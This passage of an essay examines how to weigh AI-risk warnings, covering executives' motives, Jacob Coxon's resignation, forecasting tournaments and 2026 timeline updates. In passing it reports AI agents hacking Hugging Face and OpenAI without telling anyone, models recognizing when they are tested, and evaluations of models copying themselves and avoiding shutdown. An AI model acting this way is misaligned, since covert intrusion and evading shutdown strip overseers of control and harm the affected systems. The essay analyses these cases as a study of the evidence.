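The more she suspects executives of self-interest, the less the warning should change her estimate. If she thinks every executive would give it whether or not the system was dangerous, her estimate should stay at 20%, so self-interest alone doesn't show that the system is safe. The warning should lower her estimate only if she believes, as Sam did, that companies with harmless products are more likely to issue warnings than companies with dangerous ones.

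Motives matter even less when outsiders can check the evidence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that groups of its AI agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting anyone. Priya can ask independent investigators what happened instead of relying on the company's account. Outsiders can also check arguments. An executive's argument that an AI system would resist being switched off is no better or worse because of the shares the executive owns.

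Debunking arguments also work easily against either side. If an interest were enough to discredit a belief, we would have to reject both the safety researchers' fear and the investors' confidence, although they can't both be wrong about whether the danger is serious. To discount a particular person's belief, we need some sign that they would have ignored contrary evidence. Sacrifices made for a belief suggest that the person is sincere, while having changed their mind about it before is a sign that they are open to evidence.

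### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, shows how hard it is to interpret such signs. Coxon claimed that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that the danger is real. These two claims need different kinds of support.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from exaggerating the power of Anthropic's products. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but it is unclear whether his warning would raise their value by suggesting that OpenAI's technology was powerful or lower it by encouraging strict regulation. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said but no evidence that he was right, since people also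 make sacrifices for false beliefs.

Some colleagues supported Coxon's account. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and that Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called the account broadly accurate. Coxon was therefore not alone, but safety teams attract worried people, so the two researchers' views are weaker evidence of what the companies' other engineers and executives believe.

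Critics questioned how Coxon came to his views. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) argued that before working at either company, Coxon had belonged to an organized movement of people who feared AI. Goertzel still thought the fear was heartfelt. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon spent his young adulthood among London's rationalists, a community with close ties to AI safety, but was not a major figure among safety advocates in San Francisco.

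If Coxon already feared AI when he joined, his resignation is weaker evidence of alarming discoveries inside the companies than a former skeptic's would have been. But this selection effect doesn't mean his judgment was corrupted, since he may have feared AI because he had heard good arguments. He could still report what he saw, including that AI models now routinely recognize when people are testing them. He also reported something favorable to his former employer, telling Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors.

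Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* describes a later investigation by the news site Pirate Wires, which reported that a communications firm had helped arrange Coxon's media appearances. Asked on Fox News whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, Coxon had answered, "Not at all." Neither he nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires. The report, if correct, is a reason to be more cautious about Coxon's statements about his campaign, but it did not dispute his statements about AI. The firm has worked for people in more than one camp, including the safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru.

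The huge audience for Coxon's warning is little evidence of its truth either. Jan Leike's similar post on resigning from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg suggests that the public had become more hostile to AI by the time Coxon posted, partly because of data centers, and that a claim can seem more plausible simply because people keep repeating it. Repetition can have this effect on true warnings as easily as on false ones.

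### Executives who ask for limits

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours of Dario Amodei's September call for slower AI development, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed it. Although the simplest explanation is that all four were frightened, legislators were demanding action, and Berkowitz notes that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it disliked.

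Vice President JD Vance thought AI companies' request for regulation came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their statements were just a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season stunt.

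At first, none of the companies named a model it would delay. On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen. Altman had said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. These steps probably disadvantaged the companies somewhat, but a company that wanted only to look responsible might also have accepted a six-week delay.

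Sacks's test can't settle the question. A company that sincerely feared AI might keep developing it because stopping alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival. Amodei gave a version of this reason when he wrote that American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. Sincere and insincere executives might both refuse to slow down alone, so a refusal is weak evidence of whether they are sincere. A long and expensive pause that competitors did not match would be much stronger evidence of sincerity.

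It is also unclear what self-interest would lead these executives to say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that big companies have the lawyers and staff to handle complicated rules that could overwhelm a startup, but also that the people lobbying hardest for regulation have the most to lose from a slowdown. If executives had said that AI was perfectly safe, critics would have accused them of protecting their profits. A critic who would see self-interest in either statement can't treat the warning as evidence of it, just as nobody can count every result of a safety test as a sign of danger.

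The details of the proposed rules may be more informative than the calls for regulation. Amodei's November plan includes independent audits, and Sacks objects that large companies can absorb the fixed cost while businesses with many small, specialized models cannot. That part of the plan fits the charge of regulatory capture. But Amodei also suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. This would hurt the leading companies badly, because they gain most from using each model to build its successor, although it could also hold back competitors trying to catch up.

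## What happened when people who disagreed about AI risk argued for months?

In 2022 and 2023, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute had people estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, argue for weeks or months with others who disagreed, and then estimate it again. The estimates predate most of today's AI systems, but this is a rare record of well-informed opponents trying to persuade each other for that long.

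### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered nuclear weapons, biological threats and AI. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organizers rewarded both accurate predictions and explanations that made other people's predictions more accurate. They couldn't wait until 2100 to check forecasts about extinction, so they also tried giving bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted what other participants would say.

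The table gives each group's median estimates. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The first two rows are for experts on all the risks, and the last two are for AI experts only.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
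| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Knowing a lot about AI is little help in estimating the risk of nuclear war, so part of the disagreement probably reflects broader habits of thought, such as people's sense of how dangerous the world is or their willingness to give very small probabilities.

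Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. Some commenters on the announcement blamed the format. One thought that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated questions, and a third often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Participants may therefore have failed to persuade each other partly because they argued too little.

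The estimates may also depend on how people express them. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of as a percentage, their answers were about a million times lower. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already thought about the question and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

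### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried participants

Some critics of the tournament suspected that the superforecasters had not absorbed the case for worrying about AI. Others suspected that the experts had talked too much with people who shared their views. In April and May 2023, the institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents carry out together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article about it in December 2025.

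The researchers chose 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. They also chose 11 concerned participants, a mix of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and expected them to put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded the study, and its staff recommended or approved experts for the concerned group. The researchers picked these 22 people because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

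The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below 1 million for at least a million years. Participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a call with a member of the other group, and the two summarized each other's views.

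| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median odds fell by a quarter and the skeptics' rose by a fifth, so the two medians shifted by similar proportions, although in percentage points only the concerned group seems to have moved. The remaining gap was enormous, about the same as the one Ruth and Tom started with.

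Even this small convergence owed little to the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and legislators were starting to respond. Only one of the six cited something closer to an argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one made a change only to correct a typo.

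Most people in other adversarial collaborations also do not report a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Scholars in such projects often run new experiments together. The people arguing about AI had none, so they had less reason to change their minds.

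### Did they misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the disagreement persisted. The first was that the two sides had not engaged properly or had misunderstood each other. At the end of the project, the researchers asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side. Concerned participants could explain that skeptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone would be hard, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. Skeptics could explain that concerned participants expected rapid progress, thought it would be hard to make AI pursue the goals its designers intend, and feared that competition would make developers careless.

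The researchers call this moderate evidence against the explanation that skeptics were unworried only because they hadn't heard the arguments, which seems right. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Skeptics also read a series of essays about AI by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them questioned specialists on AI risk in three seminars. If the explanation were correct, some of them should have changed their minds substantially.

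The evidence is weaker for the concerned group, who spent less time on the project and had no comparable program of reading and seminars on the skeptics' case. People can also summarize an argument without understanding why others find it convincing. Some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

### What could they learn by 2030?

Another possibility is that the groups disagreed about AI's near future and would agree more once they saw how it turned out. The researchers therefore looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's views on the larger dispute. They and the participants proposed about 250 ideas and turned 33 of the best into short forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

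Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring development by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of these estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 25%, as it must be if she is consistent. The value of such a development as a crux depends on how far each outcome would move her and how likely each outcome is. A development that would reassure her completely is of little use as a crux if its chance of happening is one in a million.

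Rosenberg and colleagues compared each crux with an imaginary crystal ball that reveals whether the catastrophe will occur. The question in this example is worth about 5% as much as the crystal ball, which was typical of the best question for each concerned participant. The best question for each skeptic was typically worth about 10%.

A crux can be very informative to one person without bringing two people closer together. In the ideal case for reaching agreement, one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both agree that catastrophe is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it does not. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so by 2030 they will agree about the risk.

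The researchers found nothing like this. Their best crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They illustrated its effect with the pair of participants for whom it had the median value, whom they called Blake and Yael.

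| Situation | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance. The researchers combined these into a probability of about 22%. The gap between Blake and Yael would grow by 7.6 points if evaluators found the abilities and shrink by 3.5 points if they didn't, so on average, learning the answer should reduce the gap by only about one point, or 5%. Most of the expected agreement comes from Yael becoming less worried if evaluators don't find the abilities.

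This doesn't show that Blake was stubborn, because someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever putting it above 1%. People with very low estimates therefore have to expect that most news will leave their estimates low. The median skeptic would have raised their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, in response to the METR finding, but gave that finding only a 1% chance of occurring.

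Most of the dispute was not about the events the researchers asked about. The researchers didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, which might have changed their estimates much more. And people may not know what would change their minds. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on a scenario in which AI kills increasing numbers of people in two incidents, their median estimate rose to 37%, but it fell to 17% when they spent about an hour on it. Concerned participants also often said that particular new policies would barely affect their estimates, yet the political response to GPT-4 led some of them to lower theirs.

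### Waiting for peers to change their minds

Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For skeptics, it was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put the chance of AI causing extinction at 5% or more. The median skeptic gave this a 5% chance and would raise their own estimate of the risk to 1% if it happened. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would say their estimates of the risk had halved. The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance and would lower theirs to 6% if it happened.

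This could be conformity, or people could be treating a trusted peer's change of mind as evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely. What superforecasters believe in 2030 will depend on what has happened by then, so a careful forecaster would treat a question about those beliefs as partly a question about events. But a conformist could give the same answers, so we can't tell from the answers which explanation is right.

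Even on the more favorable reading, the groups trusted very different people. Most skeptics who considered a change of mind among alignment researchers said it would not affect their own estimates at all. One said that these researchers seemed to think very differently, and that the effect would depend on why they had changed their minds. Finding out whether the researchers had become less worried would, in expectation, widen the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 10%. The researchers probably would not become less worried, in which case the concerned participant would become slightly more worried and the skeptic's estimate would not change.

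Trust of this kind can keep a whole group from changing its views, even if no one in it cares about approval. If each superforecaster takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing alarming has happened, they may all stay calm longer than the evidence justifies. Worried researchers can keep each other worried in the same way.

### Disagreement about the next thousand years

The groups agreed more when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or reduce average well-being below 4 out of 10. Each figure below is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

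| When one of these harms first occurs | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

Over a thousand years, the median skeptic saw a 30% chance of at least one of these harms, and the median concerned participant saw a 40% chance. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (median probabilities of 90% for skeptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450.

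Skeptics gave several reasons to expect a long delay. AI might still need people for some important tasks, as self-driving cars had. Robots might improve more slowly than software, and societies might choose not to use the most powerful systems. The concerned group thought an AI as capable as a person would speed up further research and could act in the world through people or computer networks.

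The skeptics therefore did not dismiss the danger, and several called their own estimates worryingly high. The two groups' totals of 30% and 40% were similar, but the concerned group put much more weight on extinction, while the skeptics gave more of their probability to harms that humanity would survive. A government deciding what to do this decade would also care a great deal whether the harm was expected in 20 years or 400.

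Members of the same camp did not always agree with each other. The researchers asked whether a year of global economic growth above 15% by 2070 would make an existential catastrophe more likely. Ten participants thought it would, eight thought it would make one less likely and four thought it would make no difference. Both camps had members on each side. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. If people had just been repeating their camp's opinions, we would expect more agreement within each camp.

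### Different starting points

The last explanation was that the groups had different worldviews. Rosenberg and colleagues use "worldview" to mean general assumptions about how the world works and which evidence to trust, not the preferences about hierarchy and community that Kahan means by it. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps.

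Such assumptions can produce a huge gap by themselves. Suppose a skeptic thinks that six independent things must go wrong before AI destroys humanity, and gives each a one-in-three chance. The probability of catastrophe is then (1/3)⁶, or about 0.14%. A worried person might think that six independent safeguards must all hold for humanity to survive, and give each a 95% chance. The probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. These invented figures are close to the two groups' starting medians. Both people's arithmetic is correct, but the skeptic may have overlooked other routes to disaster, or ways in which one failure makes the next more likely, and the worried person may be wrong that a single failure would be fatal.

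This explanation fits the lack of movement, since arguing about AI is unlikely to change how people think about prediction in general. But the evidence for it is the researchers' own reading of the discussions, and they didn't measure these assumptions separately. They also don't know where the assumptions come from, and suggest that professional training, personality and social incentives may all contribute. So motives could still influence which assumptions people adopt, because someone who wants to be worried, or unworried, can choose which comparison to start from.

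### Did participants look only for confirmation?

Karger and colleagues suggest that people in the tournament sought confirmation when events were unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

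But people who reason honestly could show the same pattern. Someone who thinks AI will become lethal only after it surpasses humans has no reason to predict anything unusual in the next two years. Small differences in expectations also grow with time. If one person expects AI's abilities to double every 12 months and another expects them to double every 15, their forecasts for next year will be similar, with growth by factors of 2 and about 1.7. After ten years, the factors are 1,024 and 256.

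Overestimating other people's worry is better evidence of bias, but it does not have to come from a wish to be right. People who spend their time with worried colleagues will naturally think worry is common. According to a commenter on the tournament's announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The method can also make the same bias look worse in people who give high estimates of risk. Suppose the median estimate is 1% and everyone guesses that it lies halfway between 1% and their own estimate. Someone at 25% would guess 13%, which is 12 points too high. Someone at 0.1% would guess 0.55%, which is less than half a point too low. Both have the same bias, but only the first would seem to have badly misjudged what others think. This is a reason to be careful with the tournament's finding that people who were good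 at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk.

A fair test would also check whether skeptics became extreme. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction at 0.38%, so someone who thought it impossible would differ by only 0.38 percentage points. Only worried people can look extreme when forecasts are compared in percentage points, but skeptics can too when they are compared as odds. One skeptic in the 2023 study put the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in a billion, a million times lower than the median skeptic's estimate.

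Skeptics may have had their own reasons to favor low risk estimates. Superforecasters earned their reputations mainly on questions about the next two years, when dramatic change is rare, and may have relied too much on the same habits when forecasting a century. One tournament participant suspected that experts tended to overrate the risks and superforecasters to underrate them.

Some evidence counts against confirmation-seeking among the worried participants. In the spring of 2023, six of the 11 became less worried and none became more worried, even though they could easily have treated GPT-4 as proof that they were right. They also don't seem to have been worse forecasters in general, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Confirmation-seeking may still have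 affected both sides, but the published results don't show that it affected the worried participants more or that it caused the standoff.

### Causes and values on a podcast

The people in these studies knew that researchers were watching how they argued. *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, examines arguments made for an ordinary audience. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract guests' arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. The models identified each conclusion and its premises, including some that the guests had left unstated. Two human reviewers then checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196.

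The researchers paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, excluded pairs from the same speaker, and looked for the points on which each remaining pair disagreed. About 40% of the underlying disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about what will happen, 19% were about present facts, and only 11% were about what is good or bad. Such value judgments made up about 17% of the premises in these arguments, so speakers disagreed about them less than their frequency would suggest.

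Yann LeCun argued that AI would improve gradually and that good AI systems would protect people from bad ones. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody could control a system forever if it kept rewriting itself, and that humanity would get no second chance. Both assumed that extinction would be terrible, but they disagreed about how quickly the technology would advance and whether people could recover from its failures. Values seemed to matter more when guests discussed AI companions, because some doubted that a relationship with a machine could ever be as good as one with a person. That part of the sample was small, so the difference could be due to chance.

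Koçak and colleagues think theories based on cultural worldviews would not predict this pattern, but Kahan's theory does predict that people will argue about causes and facts. Supporters and opponents of gun control, for example, agree that murder is bad but argue about whether a law would prevent it. In Kahan's theory, people's values affect which causal claims they find believable, and readers can't see that influence in a transcript. A podcast guest also has good reason to present a preference as a prediction, because listeners are more likely to accept an argument that doesn't require them to share the speaker's values.

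## Have people changed their minds as AI has advanced?

GPT-4 was new when the skeptics and the worried participants argued in the spring of 2023, and they had few events to argue about. Since then, AI has reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and broken into another company's computers, and OpenAI has published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. People who had thought these things unlikely had good reason to reconsider. Many now expect powerful AI sooner than they did, but researchers have rarely asked the same people twice how likely they think a catastrophe is.

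### How wrong were the tournament's forecasters?

Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 now have answers. Both superforecasters and experts had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities each group gave to the actual results on four measures of AI's abilities.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
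| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by a likelihood ratio of about 65. But faster progress in AI generally could explain all four, so the combined evidence is much weaker than that. Treating them as a single result and using the averages gives a ratio of only about 2.5.

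The experts may also have done better on AI partly because they tend to expect technology to advance quickly. That expectation would have made forecasts about carbon capture less accurate. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change.

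Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so we can't use the results to judge whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. The accuracy scores also cover subjects such as nuclear weapons and hydrogen prices, and someone can forecast those well without understanding AI.

Even so, the superforecasters had more reason than the experts to change their minds about the pace of AI. Suppose everyone agrees that AI is on either a fast path or a slow one, and that such a result had a 30% chance on the fast path and a 5% chance on the slow one. Someone who gave the result a 9.7% chance must have thought the fast path about 19% likely, and someone who gave it 24.6% must have thought the fast path about 78% likely. After seeing the result, the first person should raise that probability to 58% and the second to 96%. Both multiply their odds by six, but the first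 person, who was more surprised, moves 39 percentage points while the second moves 17.

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI after 2022. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts less so. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. However, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now, so a skeptic can point to predictions that came true.

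### The same people, nine months apart

The best evidence on whether individuals have changed their minds comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panel members rated how much they expected AI to affect society by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale places credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

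These are the average levels people expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The first two rows cover the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

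Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which halved the gap between them. We would expect roughly this if both groups were following the evidence, since the superforecasters had expected less progress. The public had expected the least and hardly moved, but results can't surprise people who haven't heard about them, and few members of the public follow AI's scores on mathematics tests.

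Among the 264, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level. It would be odd if the year's news had led so many people to expect much less of AI, so some of the larger changes in both directions are probably noise. The averages are more reliable. Superforecasters' most common answer also changed, from a technology of the decade in 2025 to a technology of the century in 2026.

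People can raise their estimate of AI's impact without thinking it more dangerous. Someone could move AI from level 7 to level 9, for example, because they now expect it to cure most diseases. The superforecasters raised their estimates of impact the most, yet about 70% of them thought AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. The second survey closed on May 11, before the most alarming events of 2026.

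### What the panel expects of catastrophe

A few weeks later, the expert panel estimated how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, defined as the death within five years of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. The experts gave one estimate for a world where AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and another for a world where by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their median answers.

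| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Comparing these figures with the tournament's could be misleading. In 2022, the tournament's median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Because the two surveys define a catastrophe in nearly the same way, a reader might compare that 12% with the panel's 10% and conclude that experts had become slightly less worried, or much less worried if they used the panel's 2% instead.

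Neither conclusion would be sound. The panel's experts are different from the tournament's, and many are economists or policy researchers. Each of the panel's figures also assumes a particular pace of progress, which the tournament's did not. An expert's overall estimate depends on how likely they think each pace is, so it would rise if they came to think rapid progress more likely, even if every number in the table stayed the same.

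The table shows why people can change their minds a lot about AI's progress without changing them much about catastrophe. Suppose the forecaster who raised her probability of the fast path from 19% to 58% accepts the panel's figures for 2100 and ignores any pace between slow and fast. Her estimate of a catastrophe would rise only about three percentage points, from about 3.5% to 6.6%.

Superforecasters don't seem to dismiss harm from AI in general. Their median forecast was a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The surveys don't show whether superforecasters have become more worried about extinction.

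### Shorter timelines in November 2026

Some of the most worried forecasters have publicly changed their timelines, meaning when they expect AI to reach certain abilities. The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over its own development in 2027, and in one ending it destroys humanity. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that by the end of 2025, progress looked slower than in the scenario and Kokotajlo's forecast had moved to around 2030.

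The AI Futures Project then reversed direction. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened timelines only slightly.

The largest change came in November, when Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, moved the median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The blogger Zvi quotes him in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Everyone who wrote the update now thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

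These forecasters lengthened their timelines when progress seemed slow, so they don't treat all news as a reason to expect AI sooner. But their revisions concern when powerful AI will arrive. Someone who now expects it three years earlier may think a catastrophe more likely because there is less time to prepare, but the new date doesn't show how much more likely they think it is.

Critics of the project also took the slower progress of 2025 as evidence against its predictions. Lovely's *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people that year. Two White House advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, then said that events had disproved the predictions of doom or imminent human-level AI. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI hype, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AI with general human-level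 abilities was not coming in 2027, and that even Kokotajlo now thought it unlikely this decade.

If a disappointing year was evidence against fast timelines, a year of unexpectedly fast progress must be evidence for them. The critics may still be right that 2027 is too early, but they should consider that date more likely than they did in 2025. Todd notes that Marcus had called one of the few forecasts that anticipated AI's progress in mathematics "pure fantasy."

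The main reason for the November revisions was a report by METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping. Anthropic withheld the most important data, saying it could help competitors. Later that month, OpenAI published more detailed data about its own models and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure.

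In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reaches the opposite conclusion from the AI Futures Project. Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than the influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. Naam hardly uses Anthropic's data because the company has not released enough of it. The two sides may honestly disagree about how far to trust a report whose evidence outsiders can't inspect. But anyone who shortened their timelines because of METR's report should have lengthened them at least a little after OpenAI's.

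Zvi agrees with the direction of the revisions but thinks people should have made many of them months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how quickly they were working. If forecasters could predict what METR would find, its report should hardly have changed their views. Forecasters might reply that they didn't believe the companies, which have an interest in seeming successful, until METR checked their claims. That is a good reason to wait, although outsiders still have to trust METR on the data that Anthropic withheld.

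The people who became more alarmed in November are also not independent of one another. Mother Jones points out that the AI safety community is small. Ajeya Cotra of METR and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, both issued stark warnings that month, and they are married to each other. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. To the extent that the people who became more alarmed all relied on METR's report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

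Members of this community do admit specific mistakes. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster reports expecting AI to manage software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests if the results were easy to check. The actual figure seems to be about 20. The error was hard to explain away, and the forecaster took it as a reason to expect faster progress.

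### Did the Hugging Face break-in persuade skeptics?

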